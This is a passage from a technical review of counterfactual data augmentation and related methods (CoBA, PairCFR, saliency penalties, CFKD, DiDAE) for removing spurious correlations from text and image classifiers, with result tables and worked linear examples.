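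| Closer rewrites | 48 | 92.87 | 89.99 | 78.72 | 94.76 | 91.87 |
| Looser rewrites | 89 | 92.58 | 88.20 | 78.88 | 94.93 | 91.80 |

Both kinds of rewrite beat the automatic minimal edits on Twitter, Yelp and Amazon, but they improved on training without added sentences by at most 1.5 points. Minimal human edits were best on Twitter and tied for best on Amazon. This suggests that automatic minimal edits do worse mainly because they are low in quality, rather than because they are small.

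Another comparison supports keeping the text fairly close to the original. Howard and colleagues selected either the most or the least similar of several rewrites of each sentence. The most similar rewrites gave higher accuracy on Twitter (77.7% against 77.0%) and Amazon (92.0% against 91.5%), with almost no difference on Yelp. Rewrites without the required concepts also did worse on every test except the ordinary film reviews.

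In a hand check of 50 closer rewrites, only about half had changed sentiment, so many altered examples probably carried the wrong label. RoBERTa still improved, perhaps because the benefit of varied wording outweighed the harm from wrong labels.

Larger language models make it easier to combine targeted changes with varied wording. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses one to break a text into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. It then uses several classifiers to identify the words that most affect their predictions. It treats a word as decisive if most of the classifiers rely on it, and as a possible source of spurious correlation if only a minority do.

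The language model rewrites statements that contain decisive words so that they fit a different label, and leaves statements that contain suspected spurious words unchanged. CoBA also swaps gendered words, shuffles the neutral statements and deletes some of them before the language model turns the statements back into text. A suspected spurious word therefore appears with more than one label, while the rest of the wording can vary.

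Jin and colleagues use several classifiers because removal sets found with one model may not suit another. They compared the five most important words for each of four language models. All four shared an important word in only 7% to 9% of cases on long film reviews and 14% to 27% on shorter ones, depending on the attribution method.

In the reported experiments, CoBA outperformed other augmentation methods, including earlier counterfactual ones, in most comparisons on two sentiment and two inference datasets. Its reported out-of-distribution robustness was also better. CoBA changes the label, the wording and the order of statements together, so a higher score alone cannot show that breaking spurious correlations caused the gain.

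The majority vote can also fail to filter out shortcuts that the classifiers share because they were trained on the same data. For example, they might predict "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "no". CoBA would then treat "no" as decisive, and the language model might always remove it when changing the label, which would preserve the shortcut.

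## When does it make a model worse?

Counterfactual augmentation can lower accuracy even when every altered example looks natural and has the right label, because an edit may change only some of the features that make the label true. The model can then learn to treat the others as spurious. False labels also do harm, and so may a poor choice of regions to edit. SS-CA's Counterfactual Grad-CAM variant, for example, scored slightly below the baseline.

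### Editing only some of the core features

Joshi and He demonstrate this with their linear classifier, in which core and spurious features both centre on multiples of the label *y* (+1 or −1). With unlimited data, least-squares training gives the weights

w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ · Cov(x, y),

where Cov stands for covariance. A spurious feature gets a weight because it varies with the label.

An ideal edit reverses the label and moves all the core features from the centre of the old class to the centre of the new one. If the core features are centred on *y*μ, this is a shift of −2*y*μ. The edit leaves the spurious features unchanged, so in the combined set of originals and edits they are equally common with both labels. Their covariance with the label and their weight are therefore both zero, even if the editor doesn't know what the spurious features are.

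If the editor changes only some of the core features, the others also become equally common with both labels. The model can't distinguish them from spurious features, so it gives them no weight either. In Joshi and He's pizza example, a model trained to tell "eating" from "drinking" therefore misses the change from "two" to "three".

They measure the damage by the average squared difference between a model's output and that of an ideal model, which uses all the core features and no spurious ones. In the test data, the spurious features have no relation to the label. Suppose that all features have a variance of 1 around their centres and that the core and spurious features are equally strong, with squared centres adding up to 1 for each kind. The error is 1/6 without augmentation. With incomplete edits, it is

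(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)),

where a is the edited features' share of the core features' strength. Incomplete edits are therefore worse than no augmentation if a is below 1/2. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, but their proof leaves out the covariance between edited and unedited core features, which exists because both follow the label. The proposition holds with the correction, but for a smaller range of edits.

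The table applies this to four equally strong core features. The last three columns give accuracy in percent for different relations between the spurious features and the label at test time.

| Core features edited | Squared error | Same as in training | No relation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.167 | 92 | 76 | 50 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.300 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.167 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
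| 3 of 4 | 0.071 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| All 4 | 0 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

Whether incomplete edits do harm depends on both the edits and the shift. Changing a single core feature lowers performance by 7 points when the spurious features become uninformative, but raises it by 19 when they reverse.

### Training on one kind of edit

To test the prediction on real text, Joshi and He sorted the human edits of SNLI by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original sentence pairs and 700 pairs with a single type of edit, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 original pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent on each type of edit, averaged over five samples of the training data.

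| Edits in training | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 63.6 |
| Word replaced | 81.8 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Words inserted | 71.1 | 79.0 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 68.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.2 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 70.4 |

Training on insertions lowered accuracy on four of the five other types, by 9 points for negation. Training on the other two kinds of edit did no harm here. The method looks much worse in Joshi and He's main experiment, which used a single sample of the data. Edits lowered accuracy in 11 of that experiment's 15 comparisons in which the training and test types differed. The two experiments differ largely because the baseline happened to do well on that single sample. The results therefore support the prediction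 for insertions, but support it only weakly for edits in general.

Results were also mixed on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Training on edits that changed a negation lowered accuracy on examples with replaced words from 65.8% to 63.2%, but training on edits that replaced words raised accuracy on examples with changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%.

With the training set fixed at 1,400 pairs, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He added more types of edit. Adding more examples helped less, and beyond about 2,000 examples, models trained on ordinary SNLI pairs did better on MNLI than models trained on a set with edits. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that edits had no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data. Edits changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, within the variation between runs, but lowered accuracy for RoBERTa, the stronger model, from 73.8% to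 70.0%.

Uniform edits can also strengthen a shortcut directly. Among SNLI hypotheses with a negation word, the share labeled "contradiction" was higher in the edited data than in the originals. On MNLI examples where a negation word appears without a contradiction, training with edits lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%.

Keeping edits to a small share of the training data removed most of the harm. When Joshi and He trained on 7,000 examples, of which only 10% were edits, accuracy across all types of edit rose from 71.4% to between 72.9% and 73.4%, whichever type they trained on. Insertions no longer lowered accuracy on negation. But the linear model suggests that keeping the share small protects spurious features as much as unedited core features. If edits make up 10% of the data, every feature they leave unchanged keeps 80% of its covariance with the label.

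### The problem with minimal changes

A minimal edit stops as soon as the label changes. The smaller the edit, the more core features it leaves unchanged, and those features then appear with both labels. Editors are told to keep changes small to avoid disturbing spurious features, but this also tends to leave some core features unedited.

The same applies to a removal set when the altered example gets the label "not *y*". Suppose a model recognises swans only by the neck. Hiding the neck changes the prediction, so the neck alone is a minimal removal set. Labelling the altered image "not swan" teaches the model to ignore the wings and body, which it has not yet learned to use. Keeping the label "swan", as SS-CA does, avoids this.

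### Guessing how an example came about

Some methods change the spurious feature and keep the label, so that the model learns to ignore that feature. This requires working out what the example would have looked like if the feature had been different, which can depend on circumstances that aren't recorded in the example.

In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) study what happens when a person or program considers only the most likely circumstances. Their example task is to predict whether a product review is helpful. Helpfulness depends on the content, so the reviewer's opinion of the product is spurious. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward, writing positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. The rest are sarcastic, writing positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like.

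An editor given a positive review will assume that the author sincerely liked the product, and will write a negative version. But the author may have been sarcastic and disliked it, and would otherwise have written a neutral review. The editor never writes the neutral version, so the model may still treat neutral reviews differently.

This gap exists only if the training data contain no neutral reviews. In this example, a neutral review can only come from a sarcastic person who likes the product. Reversing that opinion gives a positive review, which fills the gap.

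An example from the proof by Mouli and colleagues shows that the problem can persist even when the editor alters every possible input. Let the input be X = Z + 2U, where the spurious feature Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the hidden variable U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. An input of 1 can come from Z = −1 and U = 1, with a probability of two thirds, or from Z = 1 and U = 0. An editor who assumes the likelier case changes Z to 1 and gets 3. If Z was already 1, changing it to −1 would have given −1. Editing all four possible inputs this way pairs 1 with 3 and −1 with −3, but never 1 with −1. A model can therefore fit all the augmented data and still respond to Z.

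The remedy is to consider all likely circumstances or sample them according to their probability. Mouli and colleagues proved that guessing can fail but did not train any models, so their work doesn't show how often this matters in practice.

### What must be known about a confounder

A confounder is a variable that influences two or more others and so creates a correlation between them. For example, a hospital may send patients with certain conditions to certain doctors. A classifier trained on the doctors' notes may then learn to recognise a doctor's writing style instead of the condition.

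*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) proposes rewriting each note as every other caregiver would have written it, with the diagnosis unchanged. If the rewrites were perfect, caregiver and condition would be unrelated in the new data. The best classifier for such data also has the lowest worst-case error, however caregivers and conditions are linked.

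Imperfect rewrites can bring the confounding back. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A language model that imitates this caregiver's notes may add invented blood pressure readings, because it mistakes a fact about the patients for a habit of the writer. Feder and colleagues therefore also give the model background data M, such as the patient's vital signs. The notes that caregiver c would write for all patients then follow the distribution

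P(X(c)) = Σ P(X | C = c, M = m) · P(M = m), summed over all values m.

This formula requires the data to record who wrote each note. M must include everything that affects both the choice of caregiver and what the note would contain, and each caregiver must have seen every kind of patient that M distinguishes. Only the last condition can be checked by counting. In experiments on clinical notes and partly artificial data, the method gave higher out-of-distribution accuracy than other ways of training a model to ignore the caregiver.

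Removing a small set of words would not solve this problem, because a writing style runs through the whole note. Similarly, if most images of the digit 1 are white on green, hiding part of the digit hides both its colour and its shape.

In *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023), Reddy, Bachu and colleagues analyse such cases. They measure confounding between two features as twice their mutual information, so removing it means making the features independent. A generator can do this by randomising the core feature, every feature confounded with it, or both. This works even if the confounder is unknown, but someone must know which features to vary, and the generator must be able to vary them separately. Reddy and colleagues trained their generator on the few training images that broke the usual pattern.

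CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another, does not meet these conditions because each patch keeps its original combination of shape and colours. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of other methods on test images without confounding. AugMix combines several standard image distortions, and the methods in the last two rows use generators that change only the core feature. In the digit datasets, the combination of digit and colours or textures follows a fixed pattern in about 95% of training images.

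| Training | Coloured digits | Digits and backgrounds coloured | Digits and backgrounds textured | Hair colour in portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.8 | 50.1 | 41.8 | 91.2 |
| Unconfounded images repeated | 75.4 | 57.4 | 45.5 | 92.6 |
| CutMix | 43.7 | 32.0 | 16.6 | 91.1 |
| AugMix | 73.0 | 54.1 | 36.6 | 91.1 |
| Core feature changed, GAN | 61.3 | 41.0 | 17.5 | 90.8 |
| Core feature changed, diffusion | 80.3 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 94.7 |

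CutMix did badly on digits, as the theory predicts, though cutting up a digit also damages its shape. AugMix beat ordinary training on two datasets without separating the features. The choice of generator mattered most. A diffusion model gave the best result in every column, while the same intervention with a GAN, an older type of image generator, did worse than ordinary training. Simply repeating the unconfounded images also beat the GAN everywhere.

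Even perfect generated images only dilute the confounding if the originals stay in the training set. Suppose there are two classes and colour matches the label in 95% of the originals. Adding an equal number of generated images in which colour has no link to the label lowers the overall match to 72.5%, but it would be 50% if there were no link.

### Do the repairs work?

The most direct way to fix incomplete edits is to make them more varied. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) searches a large collection of unlabeled text for passages that suggest a different label, then gives them to a language model to use in the edit. Its edits improved out-of-distribution accuracy on sentiment and inference tasks more than other augmentation methods did. The looser rewrites by Howard and colleagues have a similar aim, but their gains were small.

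Other repairs keep the edits and change the loss. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual cross-entropy loss favours edited features. Suppose a simple model predicts label 1 with probability p for the original, whose true label is 1, and with probability q for the edited version, whose true label is 0. For a feature with value 1 in both versions, the gradient on its weight is p − 1 + q, which is zero when p + q = 1. For a feature that the edit changes from 1 to −1, the gradient is p − 1 − q. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, training leaves the unchanged feature's weight as it is but still raises the edited feature's weight.

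PairCFR adds a contrastive loss, which separates the model's representations of examples with different labels. An original and its edit differ only in the edited features, but other examples with the opposite label differ from the original in many ways. Separating the original from these examples encourages the model to use more features. With four language models, PairCFR did best on three of the four out-of-distribution datasets for each task, though some gains were slight. Qiu and colleagues also found that on shifted sentiment data, T5 trained on human edits with the ordinary loss always did worse than T5 trained with a contrastive method that used no edits.

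Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) call the neglect of unedited core features "myopia" in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*. Their remedy combines what a model learns from the originals with what it learns from the edits. Suppose an ideal classifier has weights of (1, 1, 0) for the edited core, unedited core and spurious features. In their linear analysis, training on originals gives (1, 1, 1) and training with edits gives (1, 0, 0). The cosine similarity to the ideal, where 1 means the same direction, is 0.82 for the originals and 0.71 for the edits. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (1, 0.5, 0.5), which has a similarity of 0.87.

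In practice, Fan and colleagues add two terms to the loss:

L = prediction loss + α · invariance loss + β · alignment loss.

The invariance loss treats originals and edits as two environments and penalises the model if rescaling its outputs would improve its predictions in either one. This favours features that predict the label equally well in both. The alignment loss makes an original and its edit more similar in the parts of their representations that don't affect the prediction.

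The table gives average accuracy in percent on three shifted sentiment datasets, first without the extra losses and then with them.

| Training data | Recurrent network | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 62.8 | 85.4 | 90.3 |
| With human edits | 70.6 → 74.3 | 88.4 → 90.1 | 91.6 → 93.0 |
| With automatic edits, method A | 59.0 → 60.0 | 81.2 → 84.4 | 81.6 → 87.5 |
| With automatic edits, method B | 61.9 → 64.0 | 86.8 → 87.8 | 83.8 → 88.8 |

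The losses helped every time, but with automatic edits they mostly recovered accuracy that had been lost because of the edits. In four of the six cases, the model trained with these losses was still less accurate than one trained on the originals alone, so better losses can't fully make up for poor edits.

On natural language inference, the extra losses added 1.2 to 1.7 points. Fan and colleagues also report that BERT and RoBERTa did better with human edits than with the same number of ordinary examples. This conflicts with Joshi and He's results for RoBERTa and with the results of Huang and colleagues.

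Fan and colleagues' error analysis shows how myopia can affect a prediction. One review calls a film predictable but goes on to praise its style and depth. RoBERTa trained on originals classified it as positive with 99% confidence, while the version trained with edits classified it as negative with 52% confidence. Adding the extra losses made the prediction positive again. Fan and colleagues suggest that small edits lead the model to focus on single words and neglect sentence structure, such as a contrast introduced by "but". However, they chose the examples by hand.

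A different repair deals with edits that accidentally change spurious features. For example, making an answer more accurate may also make it longer, so a reward model, which scores language models' answers, could learn to prefer length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also pairs the original and edited answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers that question, so the differences between them should not affect the score.

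### Tests with newer language models

Augmentation can still lower accuracy with recent models. *Macro* (2026) used Gemma3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, on two multilingual classification datasets. Adding counterfactuals the model wrote from a direct prompt lowered accuracy by 0.8% on one dataset and 2.2% on the other, compared with fine-tuning on the original texts alone. Counterfactuals from a version trained to write better ones improved accuracy on both. These results are in-distribution, and fine-tuning on the originals had already left little room for improvement.

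*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that directly prompted texts generally made classifiers more robust in all the languages of SIB200, a topic-classification dataset that *Macro* also used. The two results don't conflict, because *Macro* measured accuracy on the original test set, while the 2026 paper tested robustness on human-annotated counterfactuals.

Neither experiment separates the effect of incomplete edits from that of incorrect ones. Repeating Joshi and He's experiment with a current model, trained on correct edits of one type and tested on the others, would help separate them. According to *COFFEQA* (2026), counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models has "received limited attention".

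## How does removal compare with other uses of explanations in training?

Besides removing features, a developer can use an explanation to penalise the model for relying on the wrong features, edit pictures so that they suggest another class, or collect new pictures of the kind the model gets wrong. The table lists what each method requires. Researchers often compare these methods with group-based methods, which don't use explanations.

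| Method | What changes in training | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Removal sets | altered examples are added | a fill and a rule for the label |
| Saliency penalty | the loss gets an extra term | outlines of the irrelevant features in some examples |
| Plausible counterfactuals | edited pictures replace the originals | a trained classifier and an estimate of what each class looks like |
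| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | edited pictures are added | an image generator and a teacher who checks the edits |
| Selection of new images | real pictures are added | a supply of further pictures |
| Group-based methods | rare examples count for more | a label for the spurious feature in each example |

### Penalising attributions

A saliency penalty, also called an attribution penalty, makes it costly for a model to give weight to features that someone has marked as irrelevant. Chang and colleagues combined such a penalty with removal. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced the best-known version in 2017 under the name "right for the right reasons". Its loss is

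L = −ln p_y + λ · Σ (m_i · ∂f/∂x_i)² + β · Σ θ_j²,

where f is the model's output, x_i is a feature such as a pixel, and m_i is 1 if the feature is irrelevant and 0 if it is relevant. The first term rewards the right answer. The second is large if a tiny change to an irrelevant feature would change the output, and the third keeps the model's weights θ_j small.

Early results were disappointing. In work first released in 2019, Viviano and others tested several ways of making networks ignore everything outside regions marked by experts, mainly in medical images. They found no strong relation between how well a model's attributions matched these regions and how well it generalised. Chang and colleagues later found a similarly weak relation on Waterbirds.

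*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) argues that the penalty relies on a poor signal, the gradient. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change at a single point, and in a deep network it can be very different a short distance away. Suppose a hospital tag with brightness b adds 4 · (3b² − 2b³) to the logit for "diseased", where b is 0 without a tag and 1 with one. The gradient is 24b(1 − b), which is zero at both values. The penalty is therefore zero on every training scan, although removing the tag lowers the logit by 4. Removal would expose this shortcut because it tests the whole change from b = 1 to b = 0.

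Their remedy is to penalise the largest gradient anywhere near the training example. The second term of the loss becomes

λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ smaller than ε,

where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, so that only the irrelevant features vary. For the hospital tag, a search that reached b = 0.5 would find a gradient of 6. If the gradient were at most 0.1 everywhere between b = 0 and b = 1, removing the tag could change the logit by no more than 0.1.

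Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways. One tries random changes and keeps the worst, and another searches for the worst change step by step, but both may miss the true maximum. The third, called certified, calculates a range that must contain every possible gradient. This gives a guaranteed upper limit, which is usually higher than the true maximum.

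The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The three "decoy" datasets contain a planted shortcut, such as a patch whose shade of grey corresponds to the digit in training but not in testing. The ISIC skin photographs naturally contain one, because about half the benign cases show colourful patches.

| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy skin images | Decoy film reviews | ISIC | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
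| Ordinary | 22.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Earlier robust method with gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | – | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| New penalty, random changes | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| New penalty, stepwise search | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| New penalty, certified | 94.7 | 78.1 | – | 71.5 | 82.3 |

Even the original penalty did much better here than ordinary training, although most of these shortcuts are confined to a small marked area. On ISIC, the original penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the model had become insensitive to the whole picture, including the lesion. All three versions of the new penalty kept average accuracy on ISIC above 85%.

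Ghitu and colleagues report results for the certified version on four datasets. It came first on three of them, and random changes did best on the fourth, ISIC. On the plant dataset, results varied widely between runs for random changes and the original penalty, with standard deviations of 29 and 21 points, but the certified version's standard deviation was only 1 point.

The quality of the outlines matters more than their number. Ghitu and colleagues report that marking 20% of the training examples can be enough. Enlarging the outlines did the most damage, because the penalty then also suppressed core features, while shrinking them had little effect. The penalty acts only on shortcuts that someone has marked, and a model that loses one shortcut may rely more on another. A removal search starts from the model's behaviour, so it can find unmarked shortcuts, but someone must still recognise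 them as shortcuts.

### Edits labeled with another class

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, edit each training picture x into a picture x′ that a classifier assigns to a target class t. They look for the x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + γ · L(x′, t) − τ · q(x′, t) + β · (number of changed values).

The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes the classifier's prediction towards the target class. The third makes the edit plausible, since q estimates how typical x′ is of that class. The last keeps as many values as possible unchanged.

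They then train a model on the edited pictures alone, labeled with their target classes. The edits are so faint that the paper magnifies them 40 times in its illustrations. A person would therefore call many of these labels wrong, but the trained model still classifies unedited pictures correctly.

A linear example shows how this can happen. The bird cue c is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background cue b is +1 for water and −1 for land. The two agree in 95% of pictures. The target label t is +1 or −1 at random, and each edit moves the bird cue slightly towards it, to c + 0.2t. Only the edit carries information about the label, since t is unrelated to the original bird and the background. Least-squares training gives the bird cue a weight of 0.87 and the background a weight of −0.78. The negative weight helps to cancel the original bird cue and isolate the edit.

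An unedited waterbird scores 0.09 over water and 1.65 over land. Both scores are positive, so both predictions are correct. But the benefit depends on which feature the edits change. If they had changed the background cue instead, the two weights would swap, and the model would misclassify every bird on the wrong background.

Choosing targets at random also matters, because if every picture in this example got the opposite label, the model would learn to label waterbirds as landbirds. Sadiku and colleagues define the target as different from the true class but say they chose targets at random in the experiments. With two classes, a random choice would leave about half the labels correct.

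The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, in percent. The other edits are small changes made without the terms for plausibility and sparsity.

| Training pictures | Test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 65.0 |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Small edits, least-distance method | 88.6 | 63.0 |
| Small edits, limit on total change | 86.1 | 56.6 |
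| Small edits, limit on change per value | 86.0 | 61.7 |

Sadiku and colleagues say worst-group accuracy was 12 points higher than with ordinary training, though their table gives 11.1. Overall accuracy fell by about one point. The other edits did worse than ordinary training on the worst group, so changing labels and adding faint edits is not enough to improve accuracy there. On SpuCoAnimals, where large dogs are mostly outdoors and small dogs indoors, they claim an advantage over the other edits but not over ordinary training.

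They attribute the gain to better features and show attribution maps whose focus has moved from the background to the bird. Chang and colleagues found that such maps are weak evidence. A more direct test would measure how often the edits changed the bird and how often they changed the background.

### Edits checked by a teacher

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds a check of exactly this kind. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use an image generator to find out what would change a classifier's mind, then ask a teacher whether it should have. For the swan, the cycle would be:

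1. Choose a target class for the picture, such as "goose".
2. Let the generator change the picture until the classifier predicts the target.
3. Show the original and the edit to the teacher, who decides whether the core feature has changed.
4. If the bird is still a swan and only the lake has turned to grass, add the edit to the training data with the label "swan". If the bird now looks like a goose, discard the edit.
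5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged data and repeat.

One passage in the paper describes keeping the second kind of edit and giving it the target label, but the published algorithm and the 2026 follow-up papers add only the first kind.

The edits added to the training data show combinations that were rare, such as a swan on grass. The method can therefore work even when the spurious correlation has no exceptions to reweight. The teacher also makes the judgement that a removal search cannot make from the model's outputs.

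Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training, because the validation pictures usually contain the same shortcut as the training pictures. Bender and colleagues instead generate edits of validation pictures and measure the share that the teacher accepts as real changes to the core feature. A high share suggests that the classifier now depends on that feature.

They tested the method on five datasets:

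- Squares: the label is the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background goes with it.
- Smiling: the label is whether a person smiles, and a copyright tag in the corner is more or less visible depending on the label.
- Blond: the label is hair colour, which goes with the person's sex.
- Tumours: the label is whether tissue contains cancer, and the look of the slide reveals the hospital.
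- Follicles: the label is the growth stage of follicles in rat ovaries, which depends on their layers of cells but goes with their size.

A rule based only on size would classify 82% of the 1,507 follicle pictures correctly, but it would misclassify every small growing follicle and every large early-stage one. Bender and colleagues therefore report average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of label and spurious feature. The size rule would score 50% on this measure.

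The methods compared include two group-based ones. GroupDRO trains for the group with the worst performance, while Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) keeps the network's features and adjusts only its last layer, giving rare groups more weight. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC estimate a direction inside the network that represents the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to it. All experiments except the follicle ones used 1,000 training pictures and a correlation of 0.96 between label and spurious feature. With balanced classes, that means the label and the feature disagree in about 20 pictures.

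| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random variations from a diffusion model | GroupDRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumours | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

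CFKD did best on four of the five datasets. Its lead was large on Squares and Smiling but only 1.6 points on Blond, and the table has no measure of variation between runs. Its lead over DFR also shrank with a stronger starting model. On the tumour pictures, it fell from 6.8 points with a network trained from scratch to 1.6 with a linear classifier on top of UNI, a large network pre-trained on tissue images.

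Bender and colleagues say that their method, CFKD, was at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect group labels. But most of the experiments used an "oracle" teacher, a classifier trained on additional data without the artificial correlation. A developer who had such a classifier could use it directly. The comparison shows what CFKD can achieve with good feedback, but not how it compares with group labels that cost the same to collect.

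A smaller experiment on Squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6, compared teachers. A person and a program that checked edits against outlines of the core feature both improved the classifier, though less than the oracle did. When a teacher accepted and rejected edits at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so the improvement came from the feedback, not the extra pictures.

The choice of generator mattered as much as the choice of teacher. The results in the table used SCE, a generator designed to make varied edits that each change only a few features. CFKD reached 79.4% on Smiling with an older generator, ACE, but did not improve the classifiers for Squares or the tumour pictures. Two other generators made the tumour classifier worse.

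### Faster generators

SCE produces about one edit every 50 seconds, so 1,000 edits take roughly 14 hours on a single graphics card. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, replaced its gradual search with a single calculation. Their generator, DiDAE, uses a pre-trained network such as CLIP to turn a picture into a vector z. It then moves z along one direction v, which ideally stands for one concept such as hair colour:

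z′ = z + δ · v.

A diffusion model turns z′ back into a picture. The first version made about 64 edits per second on Squares and 12 on Blond. CFKD with these edits reached 91.9% on Squares and 78.3% on Blond, slightly lower than with SCE.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes an extended version that limits each move to the range of values found in real pictures. The table compares this version with SCE. Gain is the percentage of the original classifier's group error that the correction removes, so raising accuracy from 60% to 80% is a gain of 50%.

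| Dataset | Edits per second, SCE | Edits per second, DiDAE | Gain, SCE | Gain, DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 0.02 | 47.8 | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 77.0 ± 2.2 |
| Blond | 0.02 | 14.3 | 23.4 | 35.5 ± 2.3 |
| Tumours | 0.02 | 0.35 | 22.2 | 35.0 ± 10.0 |

DiDAE is far faster on the first two datasets, but neither generator is better everywhere. SCE was too slow to repeat on Blond and the tumour pictures, so those gains come from single runs.

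Each direction has a fixed meaning, so the teacher can judge it once from a few examples instead of checking every edit. On Squares this worked as well as the oracle in the one run that compared them, with a gain of 80.1% against 79.2%. On Blond the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9% because the directions mixed several concepts, so one verdict covered both good and bad edits.

DiDAE can also search for unknown shortcuts by ranking directions by how often an edit along them changes the classifier's prediction. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, this search revealed that a view down an empty railway track could make the classifier predict "freight car". Correcting this shortcut raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. However, the test set had only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, so classifying one more of those freight cars correctly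 would raise the average by 0.9 points.

One experiment tests a kind of removal inside the model instead of in the picture. The researchers deleted the spurious direction from the vectors and retrained a linear classifier on them. The gain was 53.4% on Squares and 22.6% on Blond, compared with 84.7% and 70.6% for CFKD. They suggest that large networks store the same concept in several directions, so deleting one leaves the others, as with the swan's head and neck.

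### Choosing real pictures

Explanations can also guide the collection of new data. In 2021, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee described a method that uses concept-based explanations to find which kinds of image the training set lacks, then adds images of those kinds. They reported that it gave higher accuracy than the augmentation methods they compared it with.

Real pictures have no removed regions to fill, contain no traces of a generator and show complete objects, so the usual label applies. But the method works only if such pictures exist, so removal and generation are most useful when they don't.

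### Which results can be compared?

CFKD was compared with GroupDRO, DFR and the two ClArC methods on the same datasets and with the same protocol. Bender and Morik apparently reused the 2025 figures for those four methods on Squares and Blond, since the numbers are identical. All the results come from the research group that developed both CFKD and DiDAE.

Most other comparisons across papers are unreliable. Sadiku et al. and Chang et al. both used Waterbirds, but one paper reports worst-group accuracy and the other reports accuracy on all birds with reversed backgrounds. The 2025 and 2026 tumour experiments share a dataset, but in the 2026 experiments the hospital always predicted the label correctly. The 2025 saliency penalties were tested on other datasets, and SS-CA was tested on variants of ImageNet.

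None of the main comparisons in these papers includes a model trained on pictures with minimal removal sets taken out. The closest evidence comes from removal based on human outlines. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, removal with a generated fill clearly beat a strong saliency penalty on Waterbirds with reversed backgrounds, but a penalty did slightly better at new camera-trap locations. In *Where Not to Learn*, an attribution loss did slightly better than background removal on average.

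A simple way to run the missing test is to replace the generator in CFKD's second step with a removal search and keep the teacher, the number of added pictures and the retraining the same. If the results were similar, developers could do without the generator. The follicle pictures would probably still need one, because size is not a region that can be cut out.

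## What does it cost in accuracy, and does it help against attacks?

Removing a shortcut usually lowers in-distribution accuracy, but training a model to use more core features doesn't have to. Neither change necessarily protects the model against someone who deliberately alters inputs to cause errors.

### The price of giving up the background

Suppose there are two equally common classes. A core cue points to the right class in 90% of pictures and a background cue in 95%, and within each class the two cues fail independently. Out of 1,000 pictures, the numbers are:

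| | Background right | Background wrong |
|---|---|---|
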